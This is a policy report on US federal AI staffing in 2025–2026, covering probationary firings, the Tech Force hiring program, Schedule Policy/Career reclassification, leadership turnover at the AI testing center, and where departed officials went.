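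Dismissing probationary employees is much harder to defend on grounds of efficiency than closing 18F, which at least reflected a judgment about that office's worth. A president is entitled to want fewer federal employees, but probationary status shows how recently someone took up a post, not how well they do it or whether the government needs the work. In early 2025, many of the AI specialists whom agencies had just hired were on probation.

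On 3 April 2025 the OMB director, Russell Vought, told agencies to recruit staff with experience in "designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems". Former officials complained to Bennett that agencies had just let go of people with that experience and might have to pay contractors more for it. The White House and OMB did not respond to his questions.

### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, OPM began its largest attempt to rebuild, the US Tech Force, which recruits software and data engineers, mostly early in their careers, for two years in federal agencies. OPM tests and screens applicants centrally, and agencies choose from its lists. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, agreed to help train the recruits and to lend managers. Ethics experts are uneasy about the managers, who may keep deferred pay from their employers while they work for the government.

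OPM's Tech Force program aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). In May it had hired up to 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June. On 17 November, almost eight months after the target date, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that "just about 500 engineers" were working in agencies, half the goal. The figures for May, June and November are from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM says it will reach 1,000.

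Some of the delays resemble those that Biden's officials faced. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that it took too long to bring in people OPM had already selected. Kupor found that agencies' personnel offices were not used to hiring from a central list. Pete Waterman, who runs a GSA program that approves cloud services for federal use, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He was temporarily put on administrative leave because of the post.

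The table compares the Tech Force with the two earlier efforts.

| | AI talent surge | US Digital Corps | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 250 hires in its first year | 70 fellows in the 2024 class | About 500 at work by November 2026 |
| Experience | All levels, including senior specialists | Early career | Mostly early career |
| Typical pay | Varied by post | $86,000 to start in Washington | About $130,000 to $200,000 |
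| Length | Permanent, temporary and fellowship posts | Two years | Two years |
| Afterwards | Depended on the post | Designed to lead to a permanent job | No expectation of staying |

The Tech Force has already brought in 500 people, twice as many as the surge did in its first year. That is only about one-fortieth of the number of technology workers who left the government.

Tech Force also hires different people from those who left. Most recruits enter at the two grades just below the top of the General Schedule, but a person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the usual experience for such posts. Applicants ranged from new graduates to people with a few years of work experience. The recruits may know current AI tools better than some of the people who left, and agencies can have them build software or search for fraud. But few are likely to have tested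 a frontier model for dangerous abilities or managed a large AI purchase under an agency's rules.

The Tech Force could have brought back some of the people with that experience, but OPM did not design it for that. Federal agencies normally give laid-off employees priority for jobs they are qualified for. Kupor said this rule doesn't apply to the Tech Force because of the hiring authority it uses. Former staff can still apply, but they get no advantage from already knowing the systems.

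Fixed terms are another weakness, as they were in the surge. Brookings warns that career officials who dislike a change can wait for temporary technologists to leave. The government has started to recruit more broadly. In August 2026, OPM told agencies to put technology hiring at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

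In November, a member of the House proposed a faster route from technology fellowships to permanent federal jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Without such a route or an extension of their terms, the first 500 Tech Force recruits will leave by the end of 2028, just before the next presidential term begins.

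## Schedule F and the legal protection of technical staff

In early 2025 the Trump administration mainly removed people who had little job protection. Schedule Policy/Career, which Trump first created in 2020 as Schedule F, takes protection away from employees who already have it. In June 2026 he moved about 8,000 career employees into it, nearly all of them senior.

### What ordinary protection provides

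A career civil servant's rights to notice and appeal come from two chapters of federal personnel law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). Chapter 75 covers actions against employees for misconduct or other good cause, and chapter 43 covers actions for poor performance. Under chapter 43, the employee usually gets time to improve.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model could help a novice produce a pathogen, and an appointee who wants the model on the market fires the evaluator for "poor performance". Ordinarily the agency has to state what was wrong with the work, hear the evaluator's answer and defend its decision before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order the agency to reinstate the evaluator. The agency doesn't have to do any of this if the evaluator's post is in Schedule Policy/Career.

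OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the final rule on Schedule Policy/Career, traces civil servants' job protections from the Pendleton Act of 1883, which made applicants compete for posts but left agencies largely free to fire employees. Congress required good cause and written reasons for removals in 1912, gave veterans a right of appeal in 1944, and put removals and appeals under a single system in 1978. The 1978 law excluded employees in posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character", and Schedule Policy/Career relies on that exception.

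| | Career employee after probation | Employee in Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Misconduct, poor performance or similar cause | Any reason the law does not forbid |
| Notice and a chance to answer | Required | Not required |
| Appeal | To the Merit Systems Protection Board | None |
| Complaint of retaliation | To the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency | To the employee's own agency |
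| Layoffs | Ordinary layoff rules | Ordinary layoff rules |
| Hiring | On merit | On merit |

Employees who had already earned permanent status in the competitive service keep it. They can therefore regain full protection by moving to a job outside the schedule, according to *Everything You Need to Know (and Ask!) About OPM’s New Schedule Policy/Career*, a guide for Congress by the Federation of American Scientists.

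### From Schedule F to the June 2026 order

Trump created Schedule F on 21 October 2020, two weeks before he lost the presidential election. The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU) sued within days, but the courts never had to decide the case. According to an OPM notice posted by NTEU, Biden abolished the schedule on 22 January 2021, before agencies had moved any posts into it.

Biden's officials then tried to make the schedule harder to revive. In April 2024 OPM issued a regulation that limited the 1978 exception to political appointments and let employees appeal to the board if an agency reclassified them against their will. On 20 January 2025 Trump reinstated his 2020 order and gave the category its present name. The 2024 regulation delayed the schedule, because OPM spent a year replacing it. OPM received about 40,500 comments on the replacement, counted 94% of them as opposed, and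 published a final rule on 6 February 2026 that took effect on 9 March.

Under the rule, only the president can place a post in the schedule. Trump did so on 3 June 2026 through Executive Order 14410, with a 229-page list. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, the law professor Nick Bednar (2026) counted more than 4,800 positions at 54 agencies. Some positions have several holders. OPM director Scott Kupor put the number of employees at about 8,000 and said 97% of the posts were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule.

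OPM originally expected to move 50,000 people. Bednar doubts that the administration has settled for fewer, and thinks it chose senior posts first because they are the easiest to defend in court. That view fits later events at the State Department, which was looking for more posts to convert in August, according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026).

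The order affected some agencies far more than others. The Department of Agriculture, with over 74,000 employees, has only 81 positions on the list, while the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with 518 employees, has 137. Since OMB writes the rules for agencies' use of AI, some of the people who draft those rules have probably lost their protection.

Outsiders can't easily check the list because it gives only job titles and internal numbers. More than 50 Democratic lawmakers asked for details in July, according to *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (Wagner, 2026).

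### The lawsuits

Several unions and watchdog groups are challenging the schedule, including the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant the 1978 exception for political appointees, not career staff. The administration reads the exception as covering anyone with significant authority over policy. It adds that Congress kept the exception in 1990, when it extended appeal rights to more employees.

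The challengers also argue that job protection is a form of property, which the government can't take away without notice and a hearing. Bednar considers the constitutional arguments serious but expects the Supreme Court to be less receptive to them than the lower courts.

The administration may also have made the schedule harder to challenge by having the president choose the posts. Courts can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't treat the president as an agency. However, an appeals court held earlier, in *NTEU v. Horner*, that OPM can take posts out of the competitive service only when this is "necessary" for good administration, and that courts must check whether it is.

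In August 2026 the government asked the judge to dismiss the Government Accountability Project's case for lack of jurisdiction. The challengers replied in October and asked the judge to let seven affected members give evidence under pseudonyms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* shows no ruling on the merits by the end of October, so the case had not stopped the reclassifications.

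### What counts as a policy-influencing post

OPM uses "policy-influencing" as shorthand for the wording of the 1978 exception. A post can go into the schedule only if it is policy-influencing and its holder would not normally be replaced when a new president takes office. The agency's head proposes the post to OPM with written reasons, OPM makes a recommendation, and the president decides. According to FAS, agencies are supposed to judge the duties of the post and ignore the holder's seniority, performance and political beliefs.

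The final rule doesn't define its key terms, so its reach depends largely on how broadly officials and courts read them. A moderate reading covers career staff who write regulations, advise agency leaders on policy or direct people who do. But the Congressional Research Service found a much broader reading in the administration's instructions, which cover "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" proposed regulations, guidance and other unpublished policy proposals. That could include an engineer whose manager asks for comments on a draft.

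Some technical staff are exempt from Schedule Policy/Career for now. In *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* (Kupor, 2026), OPM told agencies to leave out posts under personnel systems that Congress created for particular agencies. The exemption probably covers Homeland Security's Cybersecurity Service, which has its own pay system.

Renaming or reorganizing an office does not remove its posts from the schedule. To remove a post, the agency has to petition OPM, which passes the request to the president, according to OPM guidance.

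### An evaluator, a standards scientist and a chief AI officer

An evaluator who runs biology tests on models probably falls outside the moderate reading. The evaluator writes questions on topics such as growing viruses, scores the model's answers and reports the results, and other officials decide how to respond. The work involves company secrets, but "confidential" in this area of law has usually described a close working relationship with a political appointee. The answer could change if the evaluator regularly advised the Commerce Secretary on whether to ask a company to delay a release, because that is advice on policy. An evaluator who only comments on a draft executive order would come under the broad reading.

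A NIST scientist who drafts an AI standard is a harder case. NIST's AI guidelines are voluntary, and working out how to measure a model's error rate is technical work even when the result appears in an official document. But a draft guideline is also proposed guidance, so the broad reading covers everyone who works on it. The moderate reading plausibly covers a scientist who leads the drafting and decides what the government will recommend, but not a colleague who only supplies the measurements.

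Scientific work does not by itself exempt a federal job from Schedule Policy/Career. When commenters asked OPM to exempt grant-making staff at science agencies, it replied that the "scientific nature of a particular job is not determinative", according to the American Educational Research Association's *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule on “Schedule Policy/Career” Positions in Federal Government*. OPM expects the schedule to include people who direct which scientific projects an agency funds.

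The administration has so far been restrained at NIST. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists four NIST position descriptions, all for policy advisers and none for scientists or evaluators. It doesn't name units within NIST, so the four could include advisers at the US testing center. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another Commerce agency, controls exports of advanced technology and has more than two dozen entries, many for export policy analysts. The list does include scientists at other agencies. Bednar found epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but could not tell from the list what policy work they did.

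An agency's chief AI officer qualifies under either reading, because the job is to set the agency's AI policy, advise its leaders and apply OMB's rules. The June list includes the chief data and AI officer of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the director of the digital and AI office at the Defense Logistics Agency. An administration official told MeriTalk that the list covers chief agency officers more generally.

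The schedule doesn't cover every chief AI officer. Agencies can propose posts only from the competitive service and parts of the excepted service, which leaves out the Senior Executive Service, a separate corps of top managers with its own removal rules. Chief AI officers who are political appointees never had the job protection that the schedule removes.

### The government's case

The administration's main argument is about democracy. An elected president has to rely on thousands of career officials to turn promises into policy, and officials who are very hard to remove can obstruct a policy they dislike. OPM argues that people with this much influence should answer to the president whom the voters chose.

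Critics doubt that the list fits this purpose. Bednar found that many of the posts deal with purchasing, personnel and budgets, and have little to do with making policy. He thinks the administration wants control over managers because they direct the daily work of everyone else.

The administration also wants to remove poor performers. The June order cites surveys in which only about two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter believed they could remove a serious underperformer. This is a problem for AI work, where an agency could be unable to remove a chief AI officer who can't judge what vendors are selling.

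FAS asks what evidence OPM has that people in policy-influencing jobs perform worse than other staff, and notes that the rule sets no better standard for judging performance. The surveys concern supervisors' beliefs about the whole workforce, so they support simplifying dismissal for everyone at least as well as ending protection for 8,000 senior staff. OPM and the Merit Systems Protection Board have also proposed simplifying the ordinary procedures.

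OPM also responds to the fear that politicians will again hand out government jobs to their supporters. It points out that the reformers of 1883 deliberately left agencies free to fire people, because an official who couldn't give the vacancy to a supporter had little reason to create one. But less than thirty years later, Congress required written reasons for firings, a rule the Civil Service Commission of the time explained as a way to prevent secret charges and political pressure. An appointee may also want to fire an evaluator to get rid of an unwelcome finding, regardless of who takes the job next.

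### Candor and recruitment

Critics fear that employees who can lose their jobs suddenly will tell their leaders what they want to hear. This would be especially harmful in AI testing, because a test is most useful when it shows that a model is more dangerous, or a government system less reliable, than leaders had hoped. An evaluator could please leaders without falsifying anything, by leaving out an alarming but uncertain result.

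The administration replies that retaliation is still forbidden. Kupor's guidance says that agencies may not demand loyalty pledges, discriminate by political affiliation or punish people for reporting wrongdoing, and that they must adopt policies to enforce these rules.

Agencies now police themselves, which weakens this reply. Whistleblower complaints go to the agency's own general counsel, according to Defense One (2026). Going to court is also difficult, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Fausto* (1988) that employees whom the law excludes from chapter 75 can't contest their removal in a federal district court. A fired employee with a strong case may therefore have to persuade a lawyer who works for the agency that fired them. The administration could have answered much of this objection by leaving retaliation complaints with an independent body.

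Critics also expect the schedule to put off good applicants. The administration has offered some compensation. Under the June order, agencies must set aside a separate bonus pool for employees in the schedule, and under the final rule they can keep paying existing recruitment bonuses and student loan benefits. AI specialists from private companies are also used to jobs without much legal protection, but job security helped make up for the government's lower pay.

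It is too early to say how large this effect will be. By 12 August 2026, 137 federal job advertisements had indicated that the recruit would or might be in the schedule, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency*. A fair test would be to compare the applicants for those jobs with applicants for similar protected jobs. The effect on AI recruitment is probably small so far, because most technical jobs are below the grades that the June order covers.

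### Whether reclassification is the main threat

Reclassification explains almost none of the loss of AI staff up to mid-2026. No post was in the schedule until June 2026, long after the probationary dismissals and the closure of 18F. The number of probationary employees that agencies dismissed in less than a month in early 2025 was more than three times the number of employees the June order reclassified. Reclassification also does not by itself end anyone's employment.

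Stronger protection against reclassification would not have helped the surge recruits on probation or fixed terms, or the 18F staff who lost their jobs in a layoff.

A new OPM regulation has since changed the layoff rules for everyone, putting performance ahead of length of service in deciding who stays. This could help a recently hired AI engineer with excellent ratings, who would previously have ranked near the bottom. The change also gives more power to the managers who write the ratings.

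The administration has also fired some career officials by relying only on the president's power under Article II of the Constitution, claiming that this power lets it bypass civil service law. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that such firings violate both civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In early December another judge allowed a fired immigration judge's challenge to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

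The full federal appeals court that handles most civil service cases also agreed in June to hear the question (Wagner's *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026)). If the administration wins, it may not need the schedule to remove senior officials. Ordinary engineers might still be safe, since the constitutional argument is strongest for officials who exercise significant authority.

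The schedule could become a larger threat because the president can add posts by signing another order. If the courts accept the broad reading, the added posts could include many evaluators and standards scientists. Future presidents of either party could also add posts this way.

Schedule F may already affect technical staff indirectly. In February 2025, some probationary employees kept their jobs because a senior official persuaded OPM that their work was critical. Many of the career managers who could make that argument in the next round of cuts can now be fired without a stated reason.

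## Changes of leadership at the US testing center and the White House

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US testing center, left when the president changed, as people in such posts often do. In 2026, in the middle of an administration, the center lost two directors chosen by Trump's own officials, and the White House lost several of the advisers who shaped its AI policy. Civil service protections probably would not have prevented any of these departures, because new directors and White House advisers seldom have them.

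### The center's directors since 2025

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump took office. Under her, US AISI had signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal. She wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's future was "bright", but the new administration had not made clear its plans for the institute.

NIST had no permanent director either. Laurie Locascio had stepped down at the start of the year to run a private standards organization, Fortune reported. Craig Burkhardt, a White House appointee who had been a Commerce Department lawyer from 2003 to 2006, became NIST's deputy and acting director, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt*. By June 2025, acting officials also held at least six other senior posts at NIST, including chief counsel and chief financial officer, according to slides by NIST (2025). The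 next permanent director, Arvind Raman, took office on 30 June 2026. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026).

It is unclear who ran the testing center itself between Kelly's departure and April 2026.

| Director | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | She announced her departure soon after Trump took office |
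| Unclear | February 2025 to April 2026 | |
| Collin Burns | 20 to 23 April 2026 | The administration removed him; accounts of the reason differ |
| Chris Fall | Late April to July 2026 | He resigned; the Commerce Department says the post was always temporary |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | He also directs NIST |

Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief the Trump administration lost in about a year. That total apparently includes Kelly, whom Biden's officials appointed and who left seventeen months before Fall. More precisely, in three months the administration lost two directors it had chosen.

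### The removal of Collin Burns

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Anonymous sources told Ian Duncan of the Washington Post that Burns started as director on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. They said officials objected to his past work at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) reproduces this part of the Post's story.

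The Commerce Department gave a different account of that week. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reported that the department chose Fall while Burns was still going through the entry process. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal later corrected a line saying that Burns would leave the center, possibly because someone disputed that he had ever fully joined it.

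These accounts conflict mainly over whether the White House or the department made the decision. Burns could have been both at work and in the entry process, since new federal employees often complete paperwork in their first days. The Commerce official gave no reason for the change, so did not contradict the reason the Post's sources gave.

The Post's account is more convincing because it explains why the department would drop a director it had just picked. It also fits the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared a supply-chain risk. But all of the Post's sources were anonymous, and Burns's career was publicly known when the department selected him. Commerce officials may have chosen him without first getting the White House's agreement. Reuters reported that a White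 House official complained in October of coordination problems with the department, though not about Burns in particular.

Officials could also have hesitated out of a legitimate concern about a conflict of interest. The center evaluates Anthropic's models, and a director who had just left the company might favor former colleagues or still have a financial interest in it. Under government ethics rules, an official in this position usually sells the investment or stays out of decisions about the company. Staying out would have been awkward for Burns, because in April the center was assessing the risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

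The same difficulty would arise with almost anyone who has recently worked at a leading AI company. If the administration rules out all such people, it will have few candidates who have tested a frontier model. If it objects only to companies it is quarreling with, the choice of director will depend on which companies those are at the time. Either policy would give researchers considering a government post reason to worry.

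### Chris Fall's three months

Fall was an experienced manager of government science. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and held senior jobs at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, according to MeriTalk. None of these jobs was at an AI company, but that was not necessarily a weakness, since Kelly had also come from government and built the center with help from technical staff.

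Fall faced his main challenge in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. He held technical meetings in Washington while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at a summit abroad, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said that researchers from the center had "tested both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong", Mitchell reported. This is the company's account of the researchers' conclusions, but it indicates that the center could carry out urgent tests a few weeks after losing a director.

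Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department gave CyberScoop no further details.

The department may not have planned a short appointment from the start. In April its spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a time limit. Raman had been in office for less than three weeks when Fall resigned, so any search he led had barely begun. But if a search began before the resignation, the department at least knew that Fall was leaving.

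The department said in July that it expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks. It had not appointed one by 8 November, almost sixteen weeks later, according to ABC News. If Fall's job was always temporary, the department had more than six months to find a successor.

In the meantime, Raman has run the center while also running NIST, whose work ranges from encryption to support for manufacturers. The center's researchers can keep testing models without a full-time director. They have more trouble when a company limits access to a model or another agency wants a result changed, because someone senior then has to pursue the matter.

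### Departures from the White House

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who both came from Silicon Valley, were the main architects of Trump's AI policy. Sacks gave up his daily role in early 2026 and joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. On 6 June, four days after Trump told agencies to ask developers to submit models for voluntary testing, Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

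Sacks kept some influence. In July he argued publicly against restricting Chinese AI models, saying a ban would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with both men, continued their effort to have federal law override state AI laws, according to Axios.

Much day-to-day control passed to senior officials who already had demanding jobs. By June the main figures included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff. Anonymous sources told Axios that Bessent was clashing with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

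Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, also left in June and later joined OpenAI. Axios described his exit as a further loss of technical expertise. Advisers like Lind can be harder to replace than their better-known superiors because they are often the ones who can turn an evaluator's findings into options a cabinet secretary can act on.

Cairncross left too in November, again with two explanations. Two sources told Axios that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving early so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. They described the departure as amicable. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) relayed reports that Trump's aide Stephen Miller had pushed for him to leave, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job. Both explanations could be true, since an official already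 thinking of leaving is easier to push out.

On 19 November, the White House made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting cyber director. By 23 November, it instead planned for Jay Clayton to run the office temporarily while Davies sought Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Jay Clayton as AI czar

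Trump had already named Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to also lead a new Super Intelligence Force. He made the appointment on 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. The force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

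Clayton's appointment could settle some of the rivalry over who leads on AI. Intelligence agencies also have information that a testing center needs, such as what foreign hackers are trying to do with AI models. But Clayton had his Senate confirmation hearing for the intelligence post only in July, and by late November he was due to hold three demanding jobs. He can give only part of his time to AI, and if he leaves, all three jobs will need to be filled.

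### Shared management of the center

Formally, the testing center's director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. Lutnick made this chain of command less clear when he invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science office's director, to co-manage the center. He did so around the time Burns was removed, but it is unclear from the reports which came first.

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI, according to Reuters. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. The former officials did not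 want to be named because they feared repercussions for people still working there.

The October report described a plan to move three officials to the White House, but the reporting line described in the November report may not require anyone to move. If the three officials go as detailees, they could return to their posts at the Commerce Department, but they would probably be easier to dismiss if they took new White House jobs.

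An informal arrangement also makes it hard to know whose instructions to follow. Suppose the center's testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks, and Raman wants to warn the company at once while Kratsios wants to wait for a second test. Raman is the acting director, but Kratsios works for the president. A formal transfer would require the administration to state who decides, and Congress could then question that person.

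Cairncross's departure has made it less clear who manages the center. If his role as co-manager belongs to the cyber office, it should pass to Clayton for now and then to Davies. If Lutnick offered it to him personally, Kratsios is the only co-manager left.

The center also got a new name, CAISSI, that autumn, while it had no permanent director. Lutnick had used the previous renaming, in 2025, to announce a policy, promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The 2026 renaming matters far less than the center's reporting line, which affects who sees its findings and who can act on them.

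### The risk to the center's findings

Critics of the White House's role fear that officials will alter or mute findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this kind of work. White House officials could distort the center's work without falsifying a result, by deciding which company's model it tests first or by holding a report until after the model's release.

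Burns's removal is the strongest evidence for this concern. If the Post's sources are right, the White House has already let a dispute with one company decide who runs the center. The removal also suggests that officials could press for harsh findings about a company they dislike, as well as for findings that favor industry.

The center's halt to publication, which members of Congress were asking about by August, is weaker evidence. It came before the plan to move staff, and although Kratsios and Cairncross were already co-managing the center by then, nobody has shown that either of them ordered it.

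The Anthropic case in June suggests that the center can act independently of the White House. The administration was in open conflict with the company, and two White House officials helped run the center. Yet according to Anthropic, the center's researchers judged the company's safeguards to be very strong, and the department then lifted the controls. One case cannot prove independence, particularly as the administration may have wanted a way to end the dispute. But there is no public example so far of the White House changing a finding.

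### The prospect of influence and money

Supporters of the new arrangement argue that a small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore. Being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps a larger budget than its $10 million a year. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

In June, when Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, its contact in the government was Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. A more prominent testing center might have received the warning first and been able to check it before cabinet secretaries chose a response. Prominence also matters because test results are most useful just before a model's release, when a delay of a few days in reaching the right official can make them worthless.

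The prospect of more money is a weaker argument. The White House can ask for a larger budget, but Congress has to approve it, and its members may be reluctant to fund a center whose reports they cannot read. Moving three senior people out of such a small organization would also leave fewer experienced staff to supervise the tests.

The influence may not last, either. Cairncross helped manage the center for about seven months and left five weeks after the plan to move its officials became public. Staff who had built a working relationship with him and Lind now have to start again with Clayton or Davies. An informal reporting line depends on who holds the jobs, whereas a legal duty to send test results to a particular office would remain in place when those people leave.

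The center probably needs better access to the White House, but an informal reporting line is a poor way to provide it. Political control alone does not make a testing body untrustworthy. The president appoints the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, but the agency publishes its data, so carmakers and independent engineers can spot results that look wrong. Outsiders cannot check the testing center's results this way when it keeps its reports private.

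## Where departing officials went

Good evidence shows where six people went after leaving US government AI posts since late 2024. Three of them now work for AI companies, and all three had advised on policy or run an organization rather than tested models themselves. Almost no public information exists about the hundreds of engineers who left less prominent posts.

In March 2026 Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), an article on a conservative advocacy site. Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials in early 2025. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reported that the hires had already irritated Trump officials who worked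 on AI. But Sacks's claim covers Biden's AI staff as a group, and the news never covered most of them.

### Six confirmed moves

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, became Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to *Elizabeth Kelly*, her biography on the website of the event organizer Concordia. She joined the company in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.

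Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, the White House body for foreign and defense policy. The work he led there included export controls, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He now heads national security policy at Anthropic and is a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank, according to *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

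The third person to join a company was Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Trump announced in July 2025. After leaving the White House, Ball held fellowships at several think tanks and taught at Yale Law School, according to his own *Biography*. OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, according to Dina's *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks moves between government and industry, gives his title as head of strategic futures in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

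Elham Tabassi, US AISI's first chief technology officer, went to Brookings, a think tank. She had spent more than 25 years in the civil service and was the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used voluntary guide. Brookings (2025) announced on 30 January that she would run its AI initiative from 10 March. The announcement came two weeks before OPM ordered agencies to dismiss probationary staff, so those dismissals can't explain her decision.

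Reva Schwartz led ARIA, a NIST program launched in May 2024 to measure how AI systems perform in real-world conditions, according to IAPP's *Assessing AI's risks and impacts*. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, May 2025) gives her affiliation as Civitaas Insights, where she develops ways to evaluate AI's effects on society. Ben Buchanan, who coordinated Biden's AI policy from the White House, is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*.

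| Name | Former post | Left | Main employer since | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AISI | 5 February 2025 | Anthropic | Concordia |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator, National Security Council | 2025 | Anthropic | USCC |
| Dean Ball | Senior AI policy adviser, White House science office | After the July 2025 AI Action Plan | Think tanks, then OpenAI from June 2026 | Ball; Dina |
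| Elham Tabassi | Chief AI adviser, NIST; chief technology officer, US AISI | By 10 March 2025 | Brookings | Brookings |
| Reva Schwartz | Head of the ARIA program, NIST | By May 2025 | Civitaas Insights | Schwartz and colleagues |
| Ben Buchanan | Special adviser for AI, White House | 2025 | Johns Hopkins University | Berkman Klein Center |

Several well-known people, including two of the testing center's directors, Collin Burns and Chris Fall, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, are not listed because their next jobs are unconfirmed. Sacks is not listed because he moved to a presidential advisory panel, which is not a new employer. Paul Christiano, US AISI's first head of AI safety, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI in September 2026 but kept a post at the testing center.

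### How many went to AI companies

Three of the six now work mainly for AI companies. Counting only first jobs after government, the number is at most two, since Ball went first to a think tank. It rises to four if any tie to a company counts, because Buchanan also advises Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast.

A looser standard for inclusion in the table would also change the proportion by adding seven people. They either held posts that were not mainly about AI or have new jobs that only a secondary source reports.

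- Revolving Door Project lists three more former Biden officials at Anthropic. Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, runs the company's work with civilian federal agencies. Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee came from the National Security Council.
- James Baker ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, until the administration temporarily closed it in 2025. He joined Anthropic as a strategist, according to Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026).
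- Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, became an adviser to OpenAI in November 2026, OpenAI announced.
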